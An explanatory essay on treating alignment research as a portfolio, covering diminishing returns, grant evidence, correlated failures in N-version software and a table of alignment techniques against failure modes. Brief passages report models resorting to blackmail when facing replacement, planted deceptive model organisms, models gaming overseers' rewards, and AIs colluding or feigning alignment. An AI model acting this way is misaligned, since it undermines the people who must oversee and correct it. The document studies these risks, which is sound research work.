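# How the Variety of Researchers and Evidence Affects the Value of Alignment Research

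## Alignment research as a portfolio

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a February 2026 announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that such systems should do no unintended damage and that people should stay able to supervise and correct them. This is difficult because developers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text and then on feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a neural network made up of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out their combined effect just by inspecting them. A model may pass every test and then act differently in a situation that the tests left out. Methods that keep today's chatbots well behaved may also stop working on more capable successors.

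Alignment researchers take many approaches, each with its own methods and assumptions, and nobody knows which will succeed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which also appeared in February 2026, gives this as one reason for a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers: "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". Anyone who hires researchers or gives grants therefore has to decide how widely to spread them, and whether a varied set of people, methods and kinds of evidence is worth more than the same effort spent on the one approach that looks best.

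### The main approaches

Training methods shape a model's behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. In constitutional AI, an AI does much of the judging, using a written list of principles. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do work of this kind across the industry. This figure is rough. The reviewers qualify it with "in some sense", and they spent only about two hours on each entry.

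Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the problem to a student who sits tests set by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write what the teacher will mark as correct. A capable enough model can learn where the overseer's reward differs from the reward a perfect judge would give, and collect reward from the overseer's mistakes. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Another is to train a strong model on a weak model's labels and test whether it avoids the weak model's errors, as researchers did in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2. This work has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits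 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

Interpretability researchers look inside the trained network. Some split its internal activity into features that correspond to recognisable concepts. Others trace the steps that lead to a particular output, as the attribution graphs built by fellows at Anthropic partially do. To check whether such tools work, it helps to have a model with a known fault, so researchers deliberately make flawed models, called "model organisms" after the mice and fruit flies of biology. In 2024, for example, Hubinger and colleagues installed deceptive behaviours in language models and measured whether the behaviours persisted. However, *How to train your model organism* (2026), by a team led by Szablewski, reports that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably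 on how the test model was made, so a tool that finds a planted fault may reveal little about faults that arise in ordinary training.

Evaluations measure what a system does or could do under chosen conditions. For example, Anthropic's fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive files. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Mathematical theory is the furthest from this kind of testing. Theorists try to define notions such as agency precisely, or to prove that a training procedure must satisfy some specification in the limit of enough data, time and network capacity.

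AI control, a related line of research, assumes that a model may be misaligned despite efforts to align it, and uses monitors and restrictions to contain it. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals both for stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and for designing systems that do not attempt them. Developers combine the two approaches. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on better oversight and robust training to produce an aligned model, adds monitoring and access control in case that fails, and uses interpretability to strengthen both.

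### What treating them as a portfolio means

A portfolio is the set of approaches and researchers that a funder, laboratory or field supports at one time. Managing research as a portfolio means judging each project by what it adds to the others, which can lead to funding different projects than ranking each one separately and funding down the list.

The term "research portfolio" came from industry. Wallace and Rafols, who traced the term in 2015, note that companies had long managed their research and development as portfolios, and that the idea remains ill-defined when public funders apply it to research with social aims. In AI safety, the idea goes back at least to *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* by Krakovna (2017), who wanted different teams to work under different assumptions. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) similarly aimed for research that would cover a range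 of scenarios, from those where safety is easy to those where it is extremely hard.

AISI's Alignment Project, the fund that received OpenAI's grant, had more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in all. One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a third to a Stanford group working on a training algorithm whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. These projects have little in common, but the five criteria AISI names for its first sift (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability) all apply to a proposal on its own. AISI does not say whether the expert reviewers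 or the moderation board later weighed the proposals against one another. AISI promised another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

### How a research portfolio differs from a financial one

The comparison with investing is useful only to a limited extent. An investor's total return is the sum of the returns on each holding. If n shares each have an expected return of μ with variance σ², and their returns are independent, splitting money equally among them reduces the variance to σ²/n but leaves the expected return at μ.

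A research field's result is closer to a maximum. If one approach works, everybody can adopt it, and the failures alongside it cost only what the field spent on them. Let p₁ be the chance that the first approach works, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose two alignment approaches each have a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If they succeed or fail together, it is 20%. The expected number of working approaches is 0.4 in both cases, so comparing only averages would miss that independence nearly doubles the field's chance of success.

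The calculation favors variety by assuming that each approach keeps its 20% chance of success when two approaches split the budget. If half the money gave each only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be just under 10%, and the field would do better to put everything into one.

Risk also counts differently when a field needs only one success. Suppose a method must score 100 to be useful, and one candidate reliably scores 80 while another averages 40 but passes 100 one time in ten. Most investors would prefer the first, but the field should fund the second, because only the second can reach 100. AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment team, makes roughly this case in *The Neglected Approaches Approach*. It argues that today's dominant research agendas may be only the best of a small group of similar ideas, and that many attempts outside that group would explore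 more of the possibilities.

Sometimes success requires several parts that must all work. For example, a safe system might require both a training method that works and a test that can confirm it, each with a 20% chance of success. If the two are independent, the field gets both only 4% of the time, but if they succeed or fail together, it gets both 20% of the time. Independence therefore lowers the chance of success when every part must work, although it raises the chance when any one of several approaches would be enough. The field still needs people working on every part, because additional training methods can't replace a missing test.

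The other complication is that a research field, unlike an investor reading an account statement, often cannot tell which approaches worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce alignment research that survives extensive human checks and strongly indicates that the next model is safe to release, but is catastrophically wrong. The formula above gives the chance that the portfolio contains a working approach, but not the chance that anyone picks it over a more persuasive approach that fails.

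### Variety in researchers, approaches and evidence

"Diversity" in alignment research can refer to researchers, approaches or sources of evidence. Researchers vary in background, knowledge and habits of thought. Approaches vary in method and in what they assume about AI systems. Sources of evidence include behavioural tests, inspection of a model's internals and mathematical proof. A group can have a lot of one kind of diversity and very little of another.

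Fellows in Anthropic's fellowship program vary more in their backgrounds than in the questions they study. The program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. They choose among projects that Anthropic's mentors pitch, and their work has to fit the company's research priorities. Those priorities span several approaches, but a physicist who arrives with an unusual idea about what alignment is will probably spend her four months working on someone else's idea.

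Approaches can also vary while the evidence stays the same. Constitutional AI and reward modelling (training a second network to predict human ratings) are different methods with different strengths. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that both draw their feedback from a limited number of interactions in which a human or an AI judges what the model does. If the model behaves differently outside those interactions, neither method provides any information about that behaviour. Adding a third method that also scores outputs would not provide it. Interpretability might, because it studies the model's internals, although nobody has yet shown how to tell an internal feature that reflects robust alignment from one that reflects a superficial habit.

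A single team of like-minded engineers can collect several kinds of evidence. To catch insecure code, they can have a weaker AI read what a model writes, and they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity while it writes. Anthropic suggests that the probe might succeed where the weaker AI is fooled, since a model has less control over its activations than over its text. But the probe is less reliable when real cases differ from its training examples. The team therefore gets two sources of evidence with different weaknesses, though the same few people decided that both should look for insecure code.

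### Marginal value, and ten copies of the best researcher

Funders and laboratories decide where the next researcher or the next pound goes, but arguments about which approach is best are often not about that decision. It depends on marginal value, which is how much one more researcher or pound would add to an approach. If V(n) is the value that n researchers produce on an approach, the marginal value of the next one is V(n + 1) − V(n). This can be close to zero even when the average, V(n)/n, is high.

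When the equivalent of 500 people are already improving training methods, one more may add less than a fifth person would on some theoretical problem, even for a funder who thinks training methods matter far more overall. Following similar reasoning, AISI focused *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. But neglect alone is weak evidence that an area deserves more researchers, since some areas are empty because capable people looked and found nothing there.

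Suppose a laboratory can add either ten copies of its best researcher or ten different people who are each weaker than she is when working alone. This choice is hypothetical for humans but ordinary for AI agents that run experiments, because a laboratory can run as many copies of its strongest model as its computers allow. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would expect diminishing returns from copies of himself. This intuition leaves open how fast the returns diminish and how weak the alternative hires can be before the copies are the better choice.

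The answer depends partly on the size of the skill gap, how much the tenth copy repeats the work of the first nine, and whether the ten different people would search for solutions in different places and be wrong about different things. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a parallel question about seven alignment techniques and seven ways in which they can fail, since safeguards that all fail in the same ways protect no better than one of them. The laboratory also needs evidence good enough to pick out the one sound idea in ten, or the extra ideas will mostly take up reviewing time. People with different training take a while to understand each other, and a result may be of little use if it arrives after developers have released the system it concerns. The laboratory also can't be sure of getting the variety it hires for, because ten different people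 who read the same papers and compete for the same jobs can end up working on the same few problems.

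## Diminishing returns to one approach

Ten copies of the best researcher would usually produce less than ten times the value of one, because each copy would add less than the one before. Researchers tend to try the best ideas first, they repeat each other's work without meaning to, and the best of many similar attempts is often only slightly better than the best of a few.

### Why the next researcher adds less

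The first people to take up an approach can pick the easiest and most promising experiments, which leaves harder or more doubtful ones for whoever joins later. But if researchers have no idea which experiments are promising, the fiftieth is as likely to be useful as the first, although they will still tend to solve easy problems first because those take less work.

Duplication is a separate problem, since two teams may choose the same promising experiment. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones included it in a model of economic growth, in which

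new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas they already have, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas, but if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%. With λ at 0.5, 30 people on one approach produce √30, or about 5.5, units of ideas. Two equally good approaches with 15 people each produce about 7.7 units in total, provided the two groups don't duplicate each other's work.

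The exponent φ (phi) describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and it makes λ difficult to estimate. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the model's stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ). Heavy duplication (λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5) therefore looks the same in long-run growth data as no duplication (λ = 1, φ = 0). Economists who use the model often have to assume a value for λ, and a value that suits a whole economy might not suit thirty alignment researchers who read each other's drafts.

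Returns can diminish even when no one duplicates work. If the quality of each attempt at a problem is a random draw from a normal distribution and only the best attempt counts, the expected best of 10 draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. It is 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000, so 90 extra attempts add one standard deviation and the next 900 add only 0.7. The gains are smaller when the attempts resemble each other. If every pair of draws has correlation ρ, the expected gain over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, 1,000 attempts give only 1.6 standard deviations, about what 10 independent attempts would give.

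Assuming a bell curve may understate the returns to more attempts, because it makes extraordinary results extremely rare. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that publications, patents and impact are highly skewed across scientists. If the quality of attempts were skewed enough, the expected quality of the best one could grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would roughly triple it. Returns would still diminish, but a laboratory with a very good source of ideas would have reason to keep using it for much longer.

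### The case for logarithmic returns

In *Areas of endeavour*, a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in a field with many different problems should be roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. He assumes that the difficulty of the problems ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty is not strongly linked to benefit, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

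For example, suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10, and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest need 10 researcher-years for the first ten problems, 100 for the next ten, and 1,000 for the last ten. Each set of ten brings the same benefit on average, so each equal gain takes about ten times as much effort as the one before.

The pattern doesn't depend much on the order in which people take the problems. Under slightly stronger assumptions, it also appears when they always choose the problem with the most benefit per unit of resources. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them equally in parallel. There are 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last. The marginal return at 1,000 units of resources was about a quarter of the return at 200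 units, whereas logarithmic returns would imply a fifth.

A single problem can give the same curve, provided nobody knows how hard it is. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* supposes that a problem yields nothing until the resources spent on it reach some threshold. If the threshold lies between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, then the chance of success with z resources is

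ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an alignment problem might take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 researcher-years, the first 100 give a 50% chance of solving it, and the next 100 add only 15 percentage points. If the problem might be impossible, the funder multiplies these figures by the chance that it isn't.

The historical evidence is less rigorous than the theory. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

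He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields, but closer to its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, but alignment research is a young field, and the two relations imply quite different returns to adding people. Growing from 100 people to 400 adds as much as growing from 25 to 100 if returns are logarithmic, and twice as much if they follow a square root.

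### Dividing 30 researchers between two approaches

Suppose a funder has 30 researchers to divide between two approaches. x researchers on approach A produce a value of 2 ln(1 + x), and y researchers on approach B produce a value of ln(1 + y), so A is twice as valuable as B with the same number of people.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 5 | 8.3 |
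| 20 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 30 | 3.4 |

The best split of the 30 people puts 20 on A and 10 on B. With x people on A and y on B, the marginal values are equal when 2/(1 + x) = 1/(1 + y), which gives x = 20.3 and y = 9.7 before rounding.

Putting everyone on A is a mistake because the thirtieth person there adds only 0.07, while the first person on B would add 0.69. The funder should leave B empty only if A is more than 21 times as valuable as B, rather than twice. Dividing the researchers 25 to 5 or 15 to 15 loses about 2% of the best total, while leaving B empty loses 19%, so a funder who is unsure how much better A is can still do well by putting a reasonable number of people on each.

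The example adds the two values, which ignores the possibility that both approaches depend on the same false assumption. It also makes the first person on B the most productive one there, which favors spreading researchers out.

### Evidence from research grants

Much of the data on diminishing returns comes from grants to individual scientists. The R01 is a standard US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for biomedical researchers who run their own laboratories. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) reports that a researcher's first R01 produces about five publications on average, while a third R01 of the same size adds about one.

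Wahls also discusses an analysis by NIH staff. *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, by Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, measured citations adjusted for field and date. The return on an extra dollar was highest when an investigator received about $400,000 a year. At $200,000 and at $800,000, it was 25% to 40% as high.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They fitted the curve I = aF^b, where I is a researcher's scientific impact over four years and F is their grant funding. Returns diminish if b is below 1. For the number of papers, b was about 0.4 in animal biology and in ecology and evolution, so researchers with twice the funding published about 32% more papers. In chemistry, b was 0.84, which didn't differ significantly from 1. For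 total citations, b didn't differ significantly from 1 in any field. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure of impact.

Their comparison of one large grant with two small ones also shows the value of more attempts. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with average funding. But researchers with the same funding differed so much that the better of two chosen at random usually did well. On average, the best paper from the one better-funded researcher got 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with half the money each.

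Mongeon (2016) found the same general pattern among 12,720 researchers in Québec, using 15 years of funding data. Concentrating money on an elite generally brought diminishing returns in both the number of papers and their impact.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that funders don't hand out money at random. The biologist Carl Bergstrom made this criticism of NIH in *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, a case study on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data. If review panels are any good, researchers with large grants are better on average than those with small ones, so NIH can't use a curve drawn through different researchers to predict what would happen if it moved money between them. In Bergstrom's example, the curve flattens at the top even though each researcher has constant returns. The best researcher produces four times as much per dollar as the weakest, so moving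 money from the best to the others would reduce total output.

Fortin and Currie partly avoid this problem by also comparing the same researchers across two four-year periods. Those whose grants grew did not publish significantly more papers. But the panels chose whose grants would grow, so this wasn't a controlled experiment either.

Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used a stronger design. They tracked NIH-funded laboratories over time, controlled for fixed differences between them, and checked whether publications rose after funding rather than before it. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more publications, mostly without the laboratory's head as an author. This is good evidence that money increases output. However, they estimated one average effect per dollar, so the study doesn't show whether the effect shrinks as a laboratory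 grows.

NIH has tried to spread its money across more researchers. In 2017 it announced a cap equivalent to three R01 grants per researcher, then dropped it within about a month. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed limiting each researcher to two, three or four research grants, and estimated that a cap of three would free $2.04 billion, enough for 3,020 grants to other investigators. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* replied that the studies behind the proposal show only correlations and count papers rather than discoveries. It suggested that NIH run an experiment, randomly assigning proposals to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators and those with a single grant.

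Even a perfect study of this kind would only partly answer the question for alignment, because these data concern money per laboratory, and a funder of alignment research also has to choose how many people to put on each approach. NIH suggests that large laboratories may do worse partly because their heads can't supervise everyone. A hundred small, independent teams could avoid that problem and still all work on interpretability. The grant evidence therefore supports funding many teams more strongly than funding many approaches.

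### When an approach helps only if it is complete

The logarithmic example assumes that a partly developed approach is partly useful, which may be false for some alignment research. For example, half of a proof that a training procedure is safe doesn't provide half the protection of a complete one. If an approach reduces risk only once it is mature, returns rise before they fall, and splitting researchers between two approaches can leave both too undeveloped to reduce risk.

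Suppose two approaches each need 25 researchers to succeed and produce nothing with fewer. A funder who divides 30 researchers evenly between them gets nothing. Putting at least 25 on one approach gets one success, so the funder should choose the more valuable one.

Alignment research is small compared with machine learning as a whole, so some approaches may not have reached diminishing returns. Research is hard to do alone, and a second or third person who can criticise ideas and share tools may add more than the first did. This is plausible for a theoretical agenda with a handful of people, but less so for training methods, which hundreds of people already work on.

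There is some evidence of low thresholds in other fields. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes a critical mass of around five to eight members for a research group, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups gain further from their size. *Research groups* gives less support to the idea of a threshold, since most of the analyses it reviews found that papers per member either had no relation to group size or fell as groups grew. Lauer and colleagues found lower returns below $400,000, which also suggests that very small laboratories are inefficient. None of this would count against the split of 20 and 10 researchers, because both groups have more than eight members.

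Expensive equipment creates another kind of threshold. A half-built telescope is useless, and an alignment experiment on a large model may need more computing power than a small team can afford. But several approaches can often share the same computers, so the high cost is a reason to pool equipment rather than to put everyone on one approach.

The harder case is an approach that needs 25 people before it makes any AI system safer, even though five people could publish papers about it every year. Studies that count papers can't rule this out. The funder's best choice then depends on how well she knows the threshold. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 researchers, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. Thirty people on one approach have a 74% chance of reaching it. Fifteen have a 59% chance, so if the thresholds of two approaches are independent, an even split gives an 83%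 chance that at least one succeeds. If she instead knows that each threshold lies between 20 and 40, thirty people on one approach have a 58% chance, and an even split can't succeed because 15 people are too few for either approach.

The threshold objection is therefore strong when people have good reason to think that an approach needs a large minimum effort, not just a suspicion that some minimum exists.

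### How to tell which case applies

One sign that partial progress on a method is valuable is that people use the method before it is complete. Training on human feedback is imperfect, but developers already use it to make chatbots behave better, so improvements to it are useful now. Scalable oversight still has no documented production use at a frontier laboratory. This could be because the work hasn't reached the threshold at which it becomes useful, or because its protocols don't work.

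A funder could also ask researchers to list the parts that an approach needs before it can help, with a rough cost for each. If they can name a large, predictable piece of work, such as building a dataset that everything else requires, the approach does need a minimum investment, and its size is roughly known. Global Priorities Project gives this as a case where returns aren't logarithmic: if a task includes a known part that costs 1,000 units, the first 999 can't complete it. If researchers can't say what the minimum consists of, the wide range of 1 to 100 better describes what they know.

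Duplication is easier to observe. If independent teams keep publishing the same result within weeks of each other, extra people on that approach are already repeating each other's work, even if the field is small. The approach can probably use more people if each new team still works on something nobody else had time for.

The most direct test would be to give extra researchers to randomly chosen teams and measure something closer to safety than the number of papers, such as the share of planted faults that their tools find. If returns diminish from the start, the first additions should help most. If the approach needs a minimum number of people, additions should make little difference until the team reaches that size, and then results should improve sharply. But an approach with 20 of the 25 people it needs can look just like one that will never work, so a funder who sees no improvement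 still has to decide whether to add five more people or move the 20 elsewhere.

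## Approaches that fail for the same reason

Moving researchers to a second approach protects a field only if the second approach can succeed when the first fails. Two approaches with different methods may share an assumption about AI systems, and if that assumption is false, every approach that depends on it fails. Approaches have correlated failures when they fail together more often than they would by chance.

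### Five approaches with one assumption

Suppose a field supports five approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Now suppose all five approaches can work only if future AI systems resemble today's closely enough for the results of today's experiments to apply to them. This condition has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, and the expected number of working approaches is still one. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%.

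More approaches of the same kind can never raise this above 50%. A sixth one adds only 1.6 percentage points, while an independent approach with just a 10% chance of working adds 5.4 points. The sixth adds so little because it matters only if the first five have failed, and those failures would lower the probability that the assumption is true from 50% to 7%. The sixth approach would then have a 2.9% chance of working, so an independent approach with any higher chance would be a better addition.

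The contribution of a new approach also depends on what it assumes. Suppose again that it has a 10% chance of working overall.

| When the new approach can work | Percentage points it adds |
|---|---|
| Only if the shared assumption is true | 0.8 |
| Equally often whether the assumption is true or false | 5.4 |
| Only if the shared assumption is false | 10 |

The field can also study the assumption itself. Suppose a free and reliable test would show early on whether the assumption is true. If the assumption were false, the funder could move all five teams to independent approaches with a 10% chance each. This option would raise the field's overall chance of success from 46% to 67%. Real tests cost money and can be wrong, but a 21-point gain is large enough that even a fairly expensive and imperfect test could be worth running.

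### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem when they began using programs to control aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors. One proposed safeguard was N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million uses.

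In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

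Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities didn't prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The specification caused neither mistake. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults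 with others.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports that voting systems made from three of the 27 programs were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, though some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs. Later experiments also found that failures weren't independent and that using several versions improved reliability on average.

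The experiment is limited evidence about research. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. But it shows that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. Alignment researchers read each other's papers, so they have less reason to expect independence than students who were forbidden to talk to each other.

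Separation can also make errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against using several software versions on its 777 aircraft because the software and system engineers would have had to communicate less, and their communication was an important way to catch errors in the requirements.

### Why hard problems defeat separate teams

The usual explanation for these joint failures is that some problems are harder than others for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, θ(x) is the proportion of all programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x, so a hard input has a high θ.

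If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that might occur is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

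*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates this reasoning with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if one flight-control program fails, the aircraft may be landing in severe wind shear, which any team would have found hard to program for.

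The effect can be large. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.003% of the time, but in the example both fail 0.37% of the time. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures instead of almost all.

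Eckhardt and Lee also considered programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. To bring the failure rate of a voting system below one in a billion, an engineer would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under the pattern of difficulty they assumed. They chose the pattern for illustration because they had no data on real ones. They also showed that adding versions can make a wrong majority more likely, as it does on an input where 60% of possible programs fail.

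The same formula applies to the five alignment approaches, with two possible worlds in place of easy and hard inputs. In the world where the assumption is true, each approach fails 60% of the time, and in the world where it is false, each always fails. The average failure rate is 80% and the variance is 0.04, so two approaches both fail 68% of the time, compared with 64% if their failures were independent. A flight-control program meets many inputs, but the alignment field faces only one world, so if the assumption is false, all five approaches fail together.

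### Methods that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all teams as finding the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

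The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose two kinds of problem are equally common. Method A fails on 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second, while method B fails on 30% of the first and 10% of the second. Both methods fail 20% of the time on average. Two teams that both use A fail together 5% of the time, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. A team using A and a team using B fail together only 3% of the time.

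There is little evidence that people can achieve negative covariance on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between the difficulty functions in the data from the 27 programs. The correlation was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that case rather contrived. Using different methods can still help when the correlation is positive. If the methods are equally reliable and their difficulty functions are not identical, one version from each method should do better than two versions from the same method.

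This result also bears on how to divide effort. If a single correct version is enough, it is better to split five versions among three equally good methods two, two and one than three, one and one.

Methods are rarely equally good, so the choice of which to combine depends on both how reliable each one is and how much their weaknesses differ. If B is much less reliable than A, it may fail so often on the inputs where A fails that a second version of A would be the better choice. But two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may do better together than the two best methods.

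The second complication is more serious for alignment. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three versions must be right, and using different methods can make such a system worse. One working approach is enough for a research field only if the field can recognise it. If developers can't tell which approach works and follow the majority instead, the argument for different methods is weaker.

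### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai apply the idea of correlated failure to alignment itself. They consider defence in depth, protecting one AI system with several safeguards so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time.

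They compare seven techniques. Four are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same method with feedback from an AI (RLAIF), debate, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, developers train an AI to reproduce the combined result, and the process repeats. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals to pursue in the world.

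A failure mode, in their definition, is a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that could affect very different techniques:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance that the technique involves.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
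- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat a technique that uses some of them to check others.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, using published research, without running experiments or estimating probabilities. For instance, they count capability as a failure mode of RLHF because a system could become so advanced that people can't tell which of its statements are true and therefore can't reward the true ones. They don't count collusion as a failure mode for RLHF, since humans provide all the feedback. RLAIF is vulnerable to collusion because the AI that gives feedback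 might cooperate with the one it judges.

In this table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable. "Mixed" marks three combinations on which their own table and written argument disagree.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
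| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | mixed | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | mixed | mixed | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. They are also the cheapest to use, because all three adjust a model already trained on a large amount of text. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are rated the same on every failure mode, so on this analysis a developer who already uses one gets no new protection from the other. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failure modes, but companies racing each other may be unwilling to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that public projects would be better placed to develop them.

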